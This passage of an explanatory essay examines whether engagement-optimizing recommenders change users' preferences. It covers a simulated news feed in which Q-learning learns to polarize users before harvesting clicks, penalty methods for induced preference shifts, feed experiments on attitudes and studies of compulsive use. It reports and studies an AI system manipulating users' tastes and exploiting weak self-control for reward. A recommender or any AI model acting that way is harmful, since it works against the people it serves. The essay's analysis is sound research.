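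Their use of "exploit" doesn't imply a vulnerability. A music service could meet the definition by introducing a listener to jazz gradually, or by spacing out a favourite song so the listener doesn't tire of it. Meeting the definition doesn't settle whether the change is bad for the person, which is hard to judge if their standards change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's standards. Each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

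Tampering with a user resembles a better-known problem, in which an AI tampers with its own reward function so that the same outcomes score higher. The two seem similar because users decide whether a recommendation earns a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as changing the environment, because it doesn't alter the reward for a click. A click from Mia is worth one point before and after her interests change, and only her likelihood of clicking is different.

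The classification matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the system's observations don't depend on the hidden quantity that could be tampered with. A recommender doesn't meet this assumption, because it has to observe clicks, which depend on the user's interests. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that the system would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that such models usually come from past user data. If the system has influenced the people in that data, its influence also affects the predictions, and the incentive to change users can return.

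### A simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. Their simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earns one point, and the discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts almost as much as a click on the first. The five users start with different chances of clicking.

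| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Articles from the opposing side polarize users. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user tends to raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles, up to 75%. Left-wing articles have the equivalent effect on right-wing users, and centrists don't change. The recommender tracks only how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many the user has clicked. It has no information about the user's politics or the rules for how articles polarize users.

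The recommender learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every choice in every situation. Commercial systems would more likely use neural networks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular version because it provably converges to the best policy. A neural network might settle on a good policy that doesn't involve tampering, even if tampering would produce more reward.

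They ran 10,000 test sessions with each user after training. With left-wing users, the learned policy had three phases:

1. **Profiling.** For about the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the user's responses revealed their politics.
2. **Polarizing.** For about the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked them.
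3. **Harvesting.** For the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click.

Right-wing users went through the same three phases with left and right reversed. The centrist got articles that suited their existing preferences. The three phases also appeared with four users who were not part of the training, including one who started with a 50% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 5% chance of clicking the others.

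A rough calculation explains the middle phase. Suppose each right-wing article makes the strong left user 10% more likely to click a left-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would bring fewer than one click but raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles would then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of 18. In a session of eight articles or fewer, including even one right-wing article would reduce the total.

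### How much the simulation proves

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude baseline, which picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever has the best click rate. It performed about as well as the learned policy. They find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one was available. The result could also mean that tampering gained very little.

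The comparison can't settle this, because the baseline also polarized people. About three of the baseline's ten random articles would come from the opposing side, and each of those made the user easier to please. A cleaner comparison would follow Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition and use a policy trained on users whom the articles don't affect. The centrist comes closest to such a user, and the recommender didn't tamper with the centrist.

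The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can discover tampering when tampering works, but Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that it works. They based this assumption on studies by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. Their simulated users also never leave, whereas a real left-wing reader might close the app after three or four right-wing articles in a row, before the tampering led to more clicks.

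### The data a real system would need

Every simulated session began with the user's original preferences. A real person can be moved from a given starting point only once, so a recommender would have to learn the strategy from other people or from a simulator fitted to their behavior. Dezfouli and colleagues' trust-game adversary learned from such a simulator. It also gave up early earnings to gain more later, but it changed how much people invested over ten rounds, not their lasting tastes.

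Even the small simulated feed has about 1.6 million situations in which the recommender must choose a source. About 278,000 of these can arise at the last article, and trying all three sources once in each of those would take about 835,000 users. Real systems need far less data because a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

The data must also include the sequences of articles that tampering requires. If an earlier recommender had picked among the three sources at random, one user in 2,187 would have received seven right-wing articles in a row. If it had shown left-wing users a right-wing article only 5% of the time, one in 1.3 billion of them would have received that sequence. Data from a recommender that personalizes well is therefore less likely to show that tampering would increase engagement.

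A system could still learn the effect of a single article and assume that the effects add up. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a rise in a later click rate from 40% to 44% takes about 2,400 people who saw the article and 2,400 who didn't. Detecting a rise from 40% to 40.4% takes about 240,000 in each group. A large platform has that many users, but it must choose at random who sees the article. Otherwise it can't tell whether the article created the interest or reached people who already had it.

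Return visits are harder to learn from than clicks. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* that return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

### Deployed recommenders that look ahead

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube's early reinforcement-learning system, which chose from millions of videos and received credit for what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to register a change of mood during an evening, but not a change of interests over several months.

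The team thought it unworkable to simulate users realistically, so the model learned from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown. The usual correction gives more weight to logged recommendations that the new policy would make more often. These weights multiply over a sequence. If the new policy is three times as likely to make each of ten recommendations, one user's record counts 59,049 times as much. To avoid such extremes, the YouTube model corrected only for the present recommendation and ignored how the new policy would change later ones.

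This shortcut limits the strategies the model can find. It can learn that people tend to watch a lot after a certain video, given what earlier recommenders showed them next. In one round of training, it can't easily learn that an unpopular video would lead to more watching if different videos followed it. Repeated training could still build up such a sequence, because each version of the model learns partly from data the previous version produced.

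The largest reported gain in viewing time was 0.85%, from a better method of choosing several videos at once. Both versions in each experiment had the same reward, so this gain doesn't show what the longer horizon added. The experiments also didn't measure whether users' tastes changed.

In *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers* (Ditum, 2019), the lead researcher, Minmin Chen, says the system can "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. The "state" was the system's record of the user, including their changing interests. The remark shows that the developers hoped to broaden what people watched, which many viewers may have welcomed, but it is not evidence that the system learned to make people easier to engage.

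Kuaishou's system optimizes over a longer period. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) trained it to reduce the total time between a user's visits over many sessions. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, so a gap 14 sessions later counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app three times a day, 14 sessions is about five days.

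But the system chooses videos only indirectly, by setting eight weights in the ranking formula at each request. The weights are for responses such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The system could learn that giving more weight to follows brings a certain kind of user back sooner. None of the weights refers to a topic, though, so it couldn't easily learn to show Mia dieting videos this week so that she will watch more of them next week.

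After about 100 days, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than people whose weights came from an older search method, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. These figures can't show whether people returned because the videos suited them better or because they had formed a stronger habit. Cai and colleagues separately tested the effect of counting future sessions, but only in a simulator, where it reduced the average time until return from 2.00 to 1.96 days.

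More recent systems haven't simply planned further ahead. Matveev and colleagues' system takes more of the later choices into account than the YouTube model did, and one version simulates a listener's future responses before picking a track. But it plans only to the end of a listening session, and they tested it on a public dataset rather than on live listeners.

Pinterest went further in rewarding changes in what people look at, though its system did not plan ahead. Wang and colleagues grouped each user's past interests and looked for times the user engaged with an image unlike any of them. They doubled the weight of these cases in training because they believe people who find new uses for Pinterest stay longer. In a live test, time spent rose by 0.15%, and the share of weekly users who used Pinterest for at least two purposes rose by 0.18%.

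This nearly meets both conditions for tampering, since Pinterest expects the recommendations to broaden people's interests and the broader interests to keep them on the platform. But the engineers, not the model, linked broader interests to people staying. The model only learned which unfamiliar images a person was likely to engage with, so it did not learn to change people for a later reward. People may also welcome the change, for example if they discover woodworking this way.

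Deployed systems therefore only partly meet the conditions. Of these examples, the one that looks days ahead controls only general ranking weights. Those that choose particular items look ahead a few hours at most or use signals that engineers selected in advance. A platform could combine a long horizon with detailed control over content, but none of these papers describes a system that does.

### Why the lack of evidence is hard to interpret

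No public study has shown a deployed recommender tampering with its users. Sceptics can add that the reported gains from long-horizon methods are small, and that a platform can usually get engagement more easily by serving the interests people already have. Tampering requires the system to give up some engagement now for a later gain that is uncertain, because the user may leave first.

The main reply is that outsiders couldn't see tampering if it happened. Audits with automated accounts can't detect it, because a bot has no preferences to change. Donated viewing histories can show that someone moved from cooking to dieting videos, but not what the same person would have watched with a different recommender, or how far ahead the system was optimizing. Companies have this information, but the published YouTube and Kuaishou experiments measured only how much people used the apps. Slashdot's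 *Research Shows Recommender Systems Can Use AI To Manipulate Our Preferences*, a summary of an IEEE article, reports that Google and Facebook have used reinforcement learning in their recommenders but didn't respond to questions about it.

This reply weakens the sceptics' argument but provides no evidence that tampering occurs. A platform could look for evidence by randomly assigning people to two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they optimize engagement. Tampering would be a plausible explanation if the recommender with the longer horizon got less engagement than the other at first, and its users' tastes then moved towards content that more easily kept them watching. If tastes changed just as much in both groups, planning further ahead wouldn't be the cause.

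## Preference shift without a plan to cause it

A recommender can change what people want even if it optimizes only for the next click. Mia might start to worry about her weight because her feed kept showing her dieting videos, and the feed might have shown them only because she was slightly more likely to finish them than other videos. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants that results from what the system showed them. It is user tampering only if the system learned to cause the change in order to get more reward later.

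### One record, four explanations

Suppose Mia finished 30% of the dieting videos in her feed in January and 60% in March. There are at least four possible explanations for the increase.

| Explanation | What happened | With a different feed |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The recommender had learned that dieting videos make people easier to engage later, and showed them for that reason | No change |
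| Unplanned shift | The recommender showed whatever she was likeliest to finish, and the dieting videos made her worry | No change |
| Outside cause | Her doctor told her to lose weight | The same change |
| Discovery | She had always liked videos about nutrition but had seen too few to know it | The same change, once she had seen enough of them |

A comparison group can show, on average, what would have happened with another feed, which Mia's record can't. Suppose the platform randomly gives some users a feed that ignores their behaviour. Their completion rate for dieting videos rises from 30% to 50%, while the rate for users with the ordinary feed rises from 30% to 60%. Personalization then accounts for 10 points of the 30-point rise with the ordinary feed. Those 10 points could still come from discovery or from a change in taste.

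Random exposure also helps because it shows people a kind of video whether or not they already like it. In the Netflix experiment that Zielnicki and colleagues used to check their model, eight groups of about a million subscribers each saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, for five weeks. This measures how the extra exposure affects choices while it lasts. To look for a change in taste, a platform could afterwards give everyone the same random mix. If the extra exposure had only helped people discover what they liked, the other subscribers should catch up. A lasting difference would suggest that tastes had changed.

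People can be slow to discover their tastes, even with plenty of experience. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes never change but who has to infer them from past enjoyment. Suppose Mia gets 6 units of enjoyment from cooking and none from dieting, but believes the figures are 4 and 2. A video that combines the two gives her the 6 units she expected, so she has no reason to revise her beliefs, however many such videos she watches. When she sees a video about cooking alone, she enjoys it more than she expected and starts choosing cooking. Her viewing history now suggests a new interest, although her tastes haven't changed.

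Della Lena and colleagues also consider a provider that doesn't know what the consumer likes. The provider can slow her learning most by repeating the combinations that already dominate her history, and speed it up most by breaking them up. A random mix therefore works as a test for discovery only if it separates topics that usually appear together.

### How accurate predictions can move tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how a recommender could change people simply by giving them what they like. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for the strongest dislike. After each viewing,

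new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item

and the model rescales the result to length 1. Liking an item pulls the person's taste towards it, and disliking it pushes their taste away. The number η sets how impressionable the person is.

Suppose cooking and dieting are at right angles, and Mia's taste starts 40° from dieting and 50° from cooking. The recommender has exact values for both affinities and always shows her the kind of video she currently likes more, which is dieting. With η = 0.1, each viewing divides the tangent of her angle from dieting by 1.1.

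| Videos watched | Affinity for dieting | Affinity for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The recommender predicted her preferences correctly every time and did not factor in the future, yet her slight preference for dieting became an almost exclusive one. Someone who started 40° from cooking and 50° from dieting would have ended up with an almost exclusive preference for cooking.

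Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender that keeps repeating any item the person likes even slightly loses only a limited amount of reward, however long it continues. If Mia's affinity for dieting started at 0.17, about 30 dieting videos would raise it to 0.95. The recommender would lose about 13 points in total compared with a perfect match every time, even over a million videos. High engagement is therefore not evidence that a recommender found what someone originally wanted.

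In this model, people with different tastes also converge on whichever available item is nearest, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They suggest trying to keep tastes where they started by showing a random mix of items whose pulls balance. They prove that this works approximately if the catalogue is varied enough and people become less impressionable over time.

The model assumes a particular way that people's preferences change and leaves out boredom, as does Jiang and colleagues' simulation of narrowing interests. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers can either take a model of changing preferences from existing work, as Dean and Morgenstern did, or learn one from data.

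### Learning how users change, and penalizing it

Micah Carroll and colleagues take the second approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They propose a check a company could run before releasing a new recommender.

1. **Estimate how users change.** A neural network learns from logs of what past users saw and chose. It estimates a user's current preferences, and a fixed formula converts the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network predicts the user's response to its first list of items, adds that response to the history, and repeats the process.
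2. **Choose a baseline for acceptable change.** One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender.
3. **Penalize departures.** The recommender's reward for an item is its value to the user now, plus its value under each of the two baselines. An item earns little if only the changed user would want it.

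Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They designed the simulation so that a recommender could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

In the main test, the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them using the users' true preferences. Some recommenders considered only the next choice, while others used reinforcement learning to plan ahead.

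| Value of the items under | Next choice only, no penalty | Planning, no penalty | Next choice only, penalty | Planning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the planning recommender scored highest, at 7.49, when its items were judged by the preferences it had induced in users. Judged by users' initial preferences, the same items had slightly negative value. With the penalty, the first score fell to 5.28, but the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is unsurprising because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it. The drop of about 30% in the first score is more informative, since that score is the value an engagement metric would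 record.

The penalized planner still scores higher when each baseline gets only a fifth of the weight given to current preferences, so the result doesn't depend on weighting all three measures equally.

The recommender that considered only the next choice also changed its users' preferences. Users valued its items at 5.71 by their new preferences but only 1.99 by their original ones. Planning further ahead made the shift larger.

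A real platform would have to use the learned network for both training and scoring. When the planners trained on the network instead, their true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, so the method still worked. But the network estimated the second sum at 7.17, more than double its true value. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly understated how much the worse one changed people. A company that approved any recommender scoring above a fixed threshold could therefore approve a harmful one.

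### Who chooses the baseline

In this method, the designer chooses the baselines and their weights, so a company that profits from engagement would decide which changes in its users count as acceptable. Neither baseline is neutral, and using initial preferences penalizes changes that come from growing up, learning or recovering from an illness. It would also tend to penalize discoveries like that of Ellie House, the journalist whose Netflix recommendations helped her realize she was bisexual, because a system that infers preferences from choices can't detect a taste the user hasn't acted on yet. The penalized planner's items suited users' original preferences better (6.21) than their current ones (5.28).

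A random recommender's output depends on the catalogue, so this supposedly natural baseline can show users more of what they had been avoiding. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in which an Indian video and image platform gave about 2 million users randomly chosen posts. Users with the least previous exposure to abusive content then saw about 13 abusive posts a month, compared with 10 for similar users with the ordinary feed.

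Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they knew about everything available and could choose freely, but nobody can collect that data. They present their baselines as cautious substitutes that will sometimes flag harmless changes. In the simulation, the four recommenders ranked in the same order under both baselines, so the choice of baseline may matter little for detecting extreme shifts. It matters more for a teenager whose tastes are maturing, because the two baselines could easily give different results.

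### Users who set their own limit

People could also apply a baseline of their own. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click less when they notice that their opinions have moved too far. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. With the influence of other people left out, one version of the model is

opinion after a click = 0.5 × original + 0.3 × current + 0.2 × recommended

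If the user doesn't click, the recommendation has no effect and the user's opinion moves back towards its starting point. Suppose a user starts at 0 and the platform always recommends content at 1. If the user clicks every time, the opinion moves to 0.20 after the first click and 0.26 after the second, then levels off at about 0.29. A user who tolerates only a drift of less than 0.25 would halve their chance of clicking after the second click, and again each time the opinion reached 0.25.

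Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would take a user past the limit, the user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. In the example, the user's opinion then returns to 0. Clicking stops partly because, under the model's rule, the chance of clicking can't rise again once it has fallen. The user also loses the content's benefit. If each click brings one unit of benefit, quitting is better in the long run only for someone who minds a unit of drift at least 3.5 times as much as losing a unit of benefit.

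Cutting down doesn't always fully restore a user's earlier views, because friends who keep clicking can still pass on the platform's influence. The model also assumes that people remember what they used to think, notice the difference and can act on it. Someone with a compulsion may remember and notice but be unable to act.

### Feed experiments on attitudes

The largest body of experimental evidence on whether feeds change people concerns politics. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*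 (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and also found no detectable effect on attitudes.

These experiments removed something people had lived with for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

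| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. It didn't change which party they supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

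Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people chose to follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts, some users followed the accounts behind those posts, and the accounts stayed in their feeds when the algorithm was off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. This could also explain the null results at Meta. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, which may account for part of the asymmetry.

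The finding also complicates the choice of baseline. If a feed's influence lasts after the feed stops, a long-standing user's "initial" preferences already reflect that influence.

Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts as they load. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this for 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US campaign. After seven days with far fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than people whose feeds hadn't changed. A separate group who saw more such posts felt 2.48 degrees colder than people with unchanged feeds.

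Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, and reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so phone feeds did not change.

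Kalra's experiment in India comes closest to the random baseline, and it suggests that tastes are hard to change. Showing users random posts reduced their views of abusive content by 27% and their time on the platform by 35% in the first month. But users became 18% more likely to share an abusive post when they saw one. In surveys, their political attitudes were indistinguishable from those of people with the ordinary feed, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

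Kalra concludes that behaviour mostly reflects fixed preferences. The experiment on X suggests another reading, in which the feed had helped form those preferences and removing it was not enough to reverse them. Users who had seen little abuse provide a better test, because the random feed showed them more of it. They didn't share more, but they saw only three extra posts a month.

### Averages and individuals

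These experiments measured average effects, sometimes for broad groups, not how much a feed changed any particular person. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that Republicans and independents accounted for the shift on X, but say their sample was too small to test such differences reliably. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare. Kalra compared users by how much abusive content they had seen before.

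Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out in these averages, as the changes in sleep did in the autoplay example. If a feed makes half its users 5 degrees warmer towards the other party and half 5 degrees colder, the average stays the same and people's feelings only become slightly more spread out. Assuming feelings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the standard deviation would rise to about 20.6, and a test would need roughly 8,500 people per group to detect the increase. About 250 per group would be enough if everyone moved 5 degrees in the same direction. None of the groups in the experiments on X was large enough to detect the wider spread.

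Measuring one person's shift is even harder. A researcher could switch Mia between two feeds, much as HeartSteps varied its suggestions, but if the first feed had permanently changed what she wants, that change would persist during the second.

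## Compulsive use and the engagement signal

Tom wanted to avoid betting clips before his feed started showing them, and he still wants to avoid them after spending an evening watching them. If this keeps happening, it is compulsive use, meaning repeated use that a person has trouble limiting and would, on reflection, reduce. A recommender rewarded for watch time can gain from compulsive use without changing anyone's preferences.

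### Habit, self-control and addiction

Heavy use of an app can have several different causes, though people often call all of it addiction. In psychology, a habit is behaviour that a cue triggers automatically, such as opening Instagram whenever a bus is late. Anderson and Wood (2021) looked for such habits by studying a 2008 redesign of Facebook. The redesign hindered posting only for frequent, habitual users, which suggests that it disrupted something they had been doing without thinking. Economists define habit more broadly, as using something today raising demand for it tomorrow. A habit in either sense can be good for the person who has it.

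A self-control problem occurs when someone uses a service more than they would have chosen in advance. It can happen once, as when a person plans to watch one episode and watches three. Use becomes compulsive when this keeps happening and the person struggles to prevent it.

Clinical addiction requires more than this. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists its typical symptoms as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal, and carrying on despite harm. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) points out that the DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual in American psychiatry, recognizes gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction. The World Health Organization's manual doesn't list social media addiction either, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. A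 psychiatrist could therefore have diagnosed Tom's gambling, but not the hours he spends watching other people gamble.

### A regretted hour and an endorsed hour

Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula that gives expected viewing time a weight of 4 and has no term for regret. Suppose the weight means 4 points per minute. Sara watches an hour of astronomy lectures and is glad she did. Tom watches an hour of betting clips and wishes he had gone to bed. If none of the videos is clickbait or anything else the formula penalizes, both hours score 240 points, and both count as successes in the next round of training.

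Counting return visits could solve the problem if people avoided apps that waste their evenings. The table adds the minutes a person is expected to watch tomorrow, assuming every visit lasts an hour.

| Today's hour | Chance of returning tomorrow | Expected minutes over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 80% | 108 |
| Regretted, and the person tends to stay away | 50% | 90 |
| Regretted, but habit brings the person back | 80% | 108 |
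| Regretted, and craving brings the person back | 90% | 114 |

Return visits count against an hour the person regrets only if they decide on reflection whether to come back, as the user does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. If they open the app in response to a cue, a regretted hour and one they don't regret look the same when measured by return visits. If they open it out of craving, the regretted hour looks better. People also return for reasons unrelated to the last session. Allcott and colleagues cite research on users who would prefer that a platform didn't exist but stay because leaving would cut them off from their friends.

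Even when regret keeps Tom away, the system may be slow to detect it. Detecting a fall in his return rate from 80% to 50% takes about 36 evenings of each kind, by the earlier sample-size formula. Pooling data from many users is faster but shows only the average effect, and most viewers of betting clips may enjoy them.

A choice made in advance distinguishes Tom's hour from Sara's more reliably. If the app asked them on Monday how long it should let them watch on Tuesday, Tom might say ten minutes, while Sara would see no need for a limit.

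### How much use people would give up in advance

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used choices of this kind to estimate how much social media use results from self-control problems. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

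The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The evidence of habit is that they still used the apps less than the control group after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

The limit treatment let people set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. In most cases they couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

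Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model:

1. **Price.** A charge of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar of the charge reduced it by about 22 minutes.
2. **Temptation.** In the first three weeks, limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have done. The model treats this amount as the strength of temptation.
3. **Habit.** An extra minute of use a day in one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and about 0.49 in total. That extra use strengthens the habit further, so the long-run effect of temptation is 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.

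In the model, self-control problems account for 48 of the 153 minutes a day that participants had been using the apps, or 31%. Only about half of those 48 minutes were directly observed in the experiment, and the other half depends on the model's account of habit. Under that account, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

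Other choices in the analysis probably made the estimate too low. Most alternative versions of the model gave larger effects, and so did weighting the sample to resemble US adults. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and offering the limits alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so popular, and it included nobody under 18.

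In the 2026 summary, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott and colleagues inferred this spread from how strict people's limits were, so someone who had a serious problem but didn't admit it would appear to have none. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

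This is good evidence that many people use social media more than they would choose to, and that some are much more vulnerable than others. It doesn't show that recommenders are responsible, because the experiment didn't change what any app recommended.

There seems to be no direct replication, but a later study of a different kind of app, a US platform for short dramas, found an even larger gap. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) gives the abstract of the paper, by Renjie Bao of Princeton University. Viewers top up their accounts from a price menu, and Bao used their purchases to infer how much they planned to watch. Paying viewers watched 82.1% more than they intended, so about 45% of their viewing was unplanned. People who pay for such dramas may find them unusually hard to resist, so the figure may not apply to other viewers.

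Bao's explanation is the length of the episodes. He estimates that temptation lasts about 11 minutes on average, while an episode lasts about one minute, so viewers finish each episode still tempted to watch another. A platform can benefit from this without learning anything about the person watching.

### Turning personalization off

Two experiments tested more directly whether adapting to the individual makes people use an app more than they want to. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes one in which researchers paid some participants to switch off Douyin's personalization for four weeks and others to stop using the app entirely. Afterwards, those who had switched off personalization used Douyin less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and had a more negative view of the app. Those who had given up Douyin showed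 no significant change in use once they could return to it.

If this were only a habit that fades with disuse, a month away from the app should have weakened it at least as much as a month with a duller feed. Perhaps people who stayed learned to expect less from Douyin, while those who left remembered the feed at its best.

*For you vs. for everyone* followed 88 TikTok users for one week with their ordinary feed and a second with a less personalized one. In the second week, they used TikTok less often and for less time, and they reported more self-regulation but less enjoyment. Everyone had the two weeks in the same order, so part of the change may have come from taking part in a study. The loss of enjoyment suggests that personalization had been giving people more of what they liked as well as making the app harder to put down. Neither experiment can separate what the system had learned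 about people's weaknesses from what it had learned about their tastes.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, the psychologists who studied the Facebook redesign, argue that most heavy use is habit and that calling it addiction does harm. In their study of Instagram users in the United States (summarized in Nature Asia, 2025), 18% of participants said they felt "somewhat addicted" and 5% "substantially" addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction (NDTV). In a second sample of 824 users, Anderson and Wood asked some people to think of their scrolling as an addiction and told others it was a habit. The first group reported less control over their use and blamed themselves more.

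Questionnaires can also make ordinary behaviour look like a disorder. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate addiction". But one of those signs was checking the phone on waking, which more than 70% of participants did.

The measured harm is also modest on average. The bonus treatment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for the United States. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

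Much of this disagreement is about what "addiction" means. Anderson and Wood's 2% is the share of people who have clinical symptoms, while the 31% is the share of time that people would rather have spent on something else, so both figures can be right. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as a combination of habit and self-control problems, a definition that doesn't require withdrawal or serious harm. They also relied on recorded phone use and on limits with real consequences, so their main result doesn't depend on whether people describe themselves as addicted. Losses can be small on average and still be large for the 13% at the top of the range. Neither study covers teenagers, who may form habits more easily and be less aware of them.

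### TikTok's "habit moment"

OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that TikTok had worked out that it takes 260 videos to form a viewing habit. This figure is the most widely quoted evidence that a company measured how its users get hooked. It became public in October 2024, when radio reporters recovered passages that Kentucky had tried to black out in its lawsuit against TikTok.

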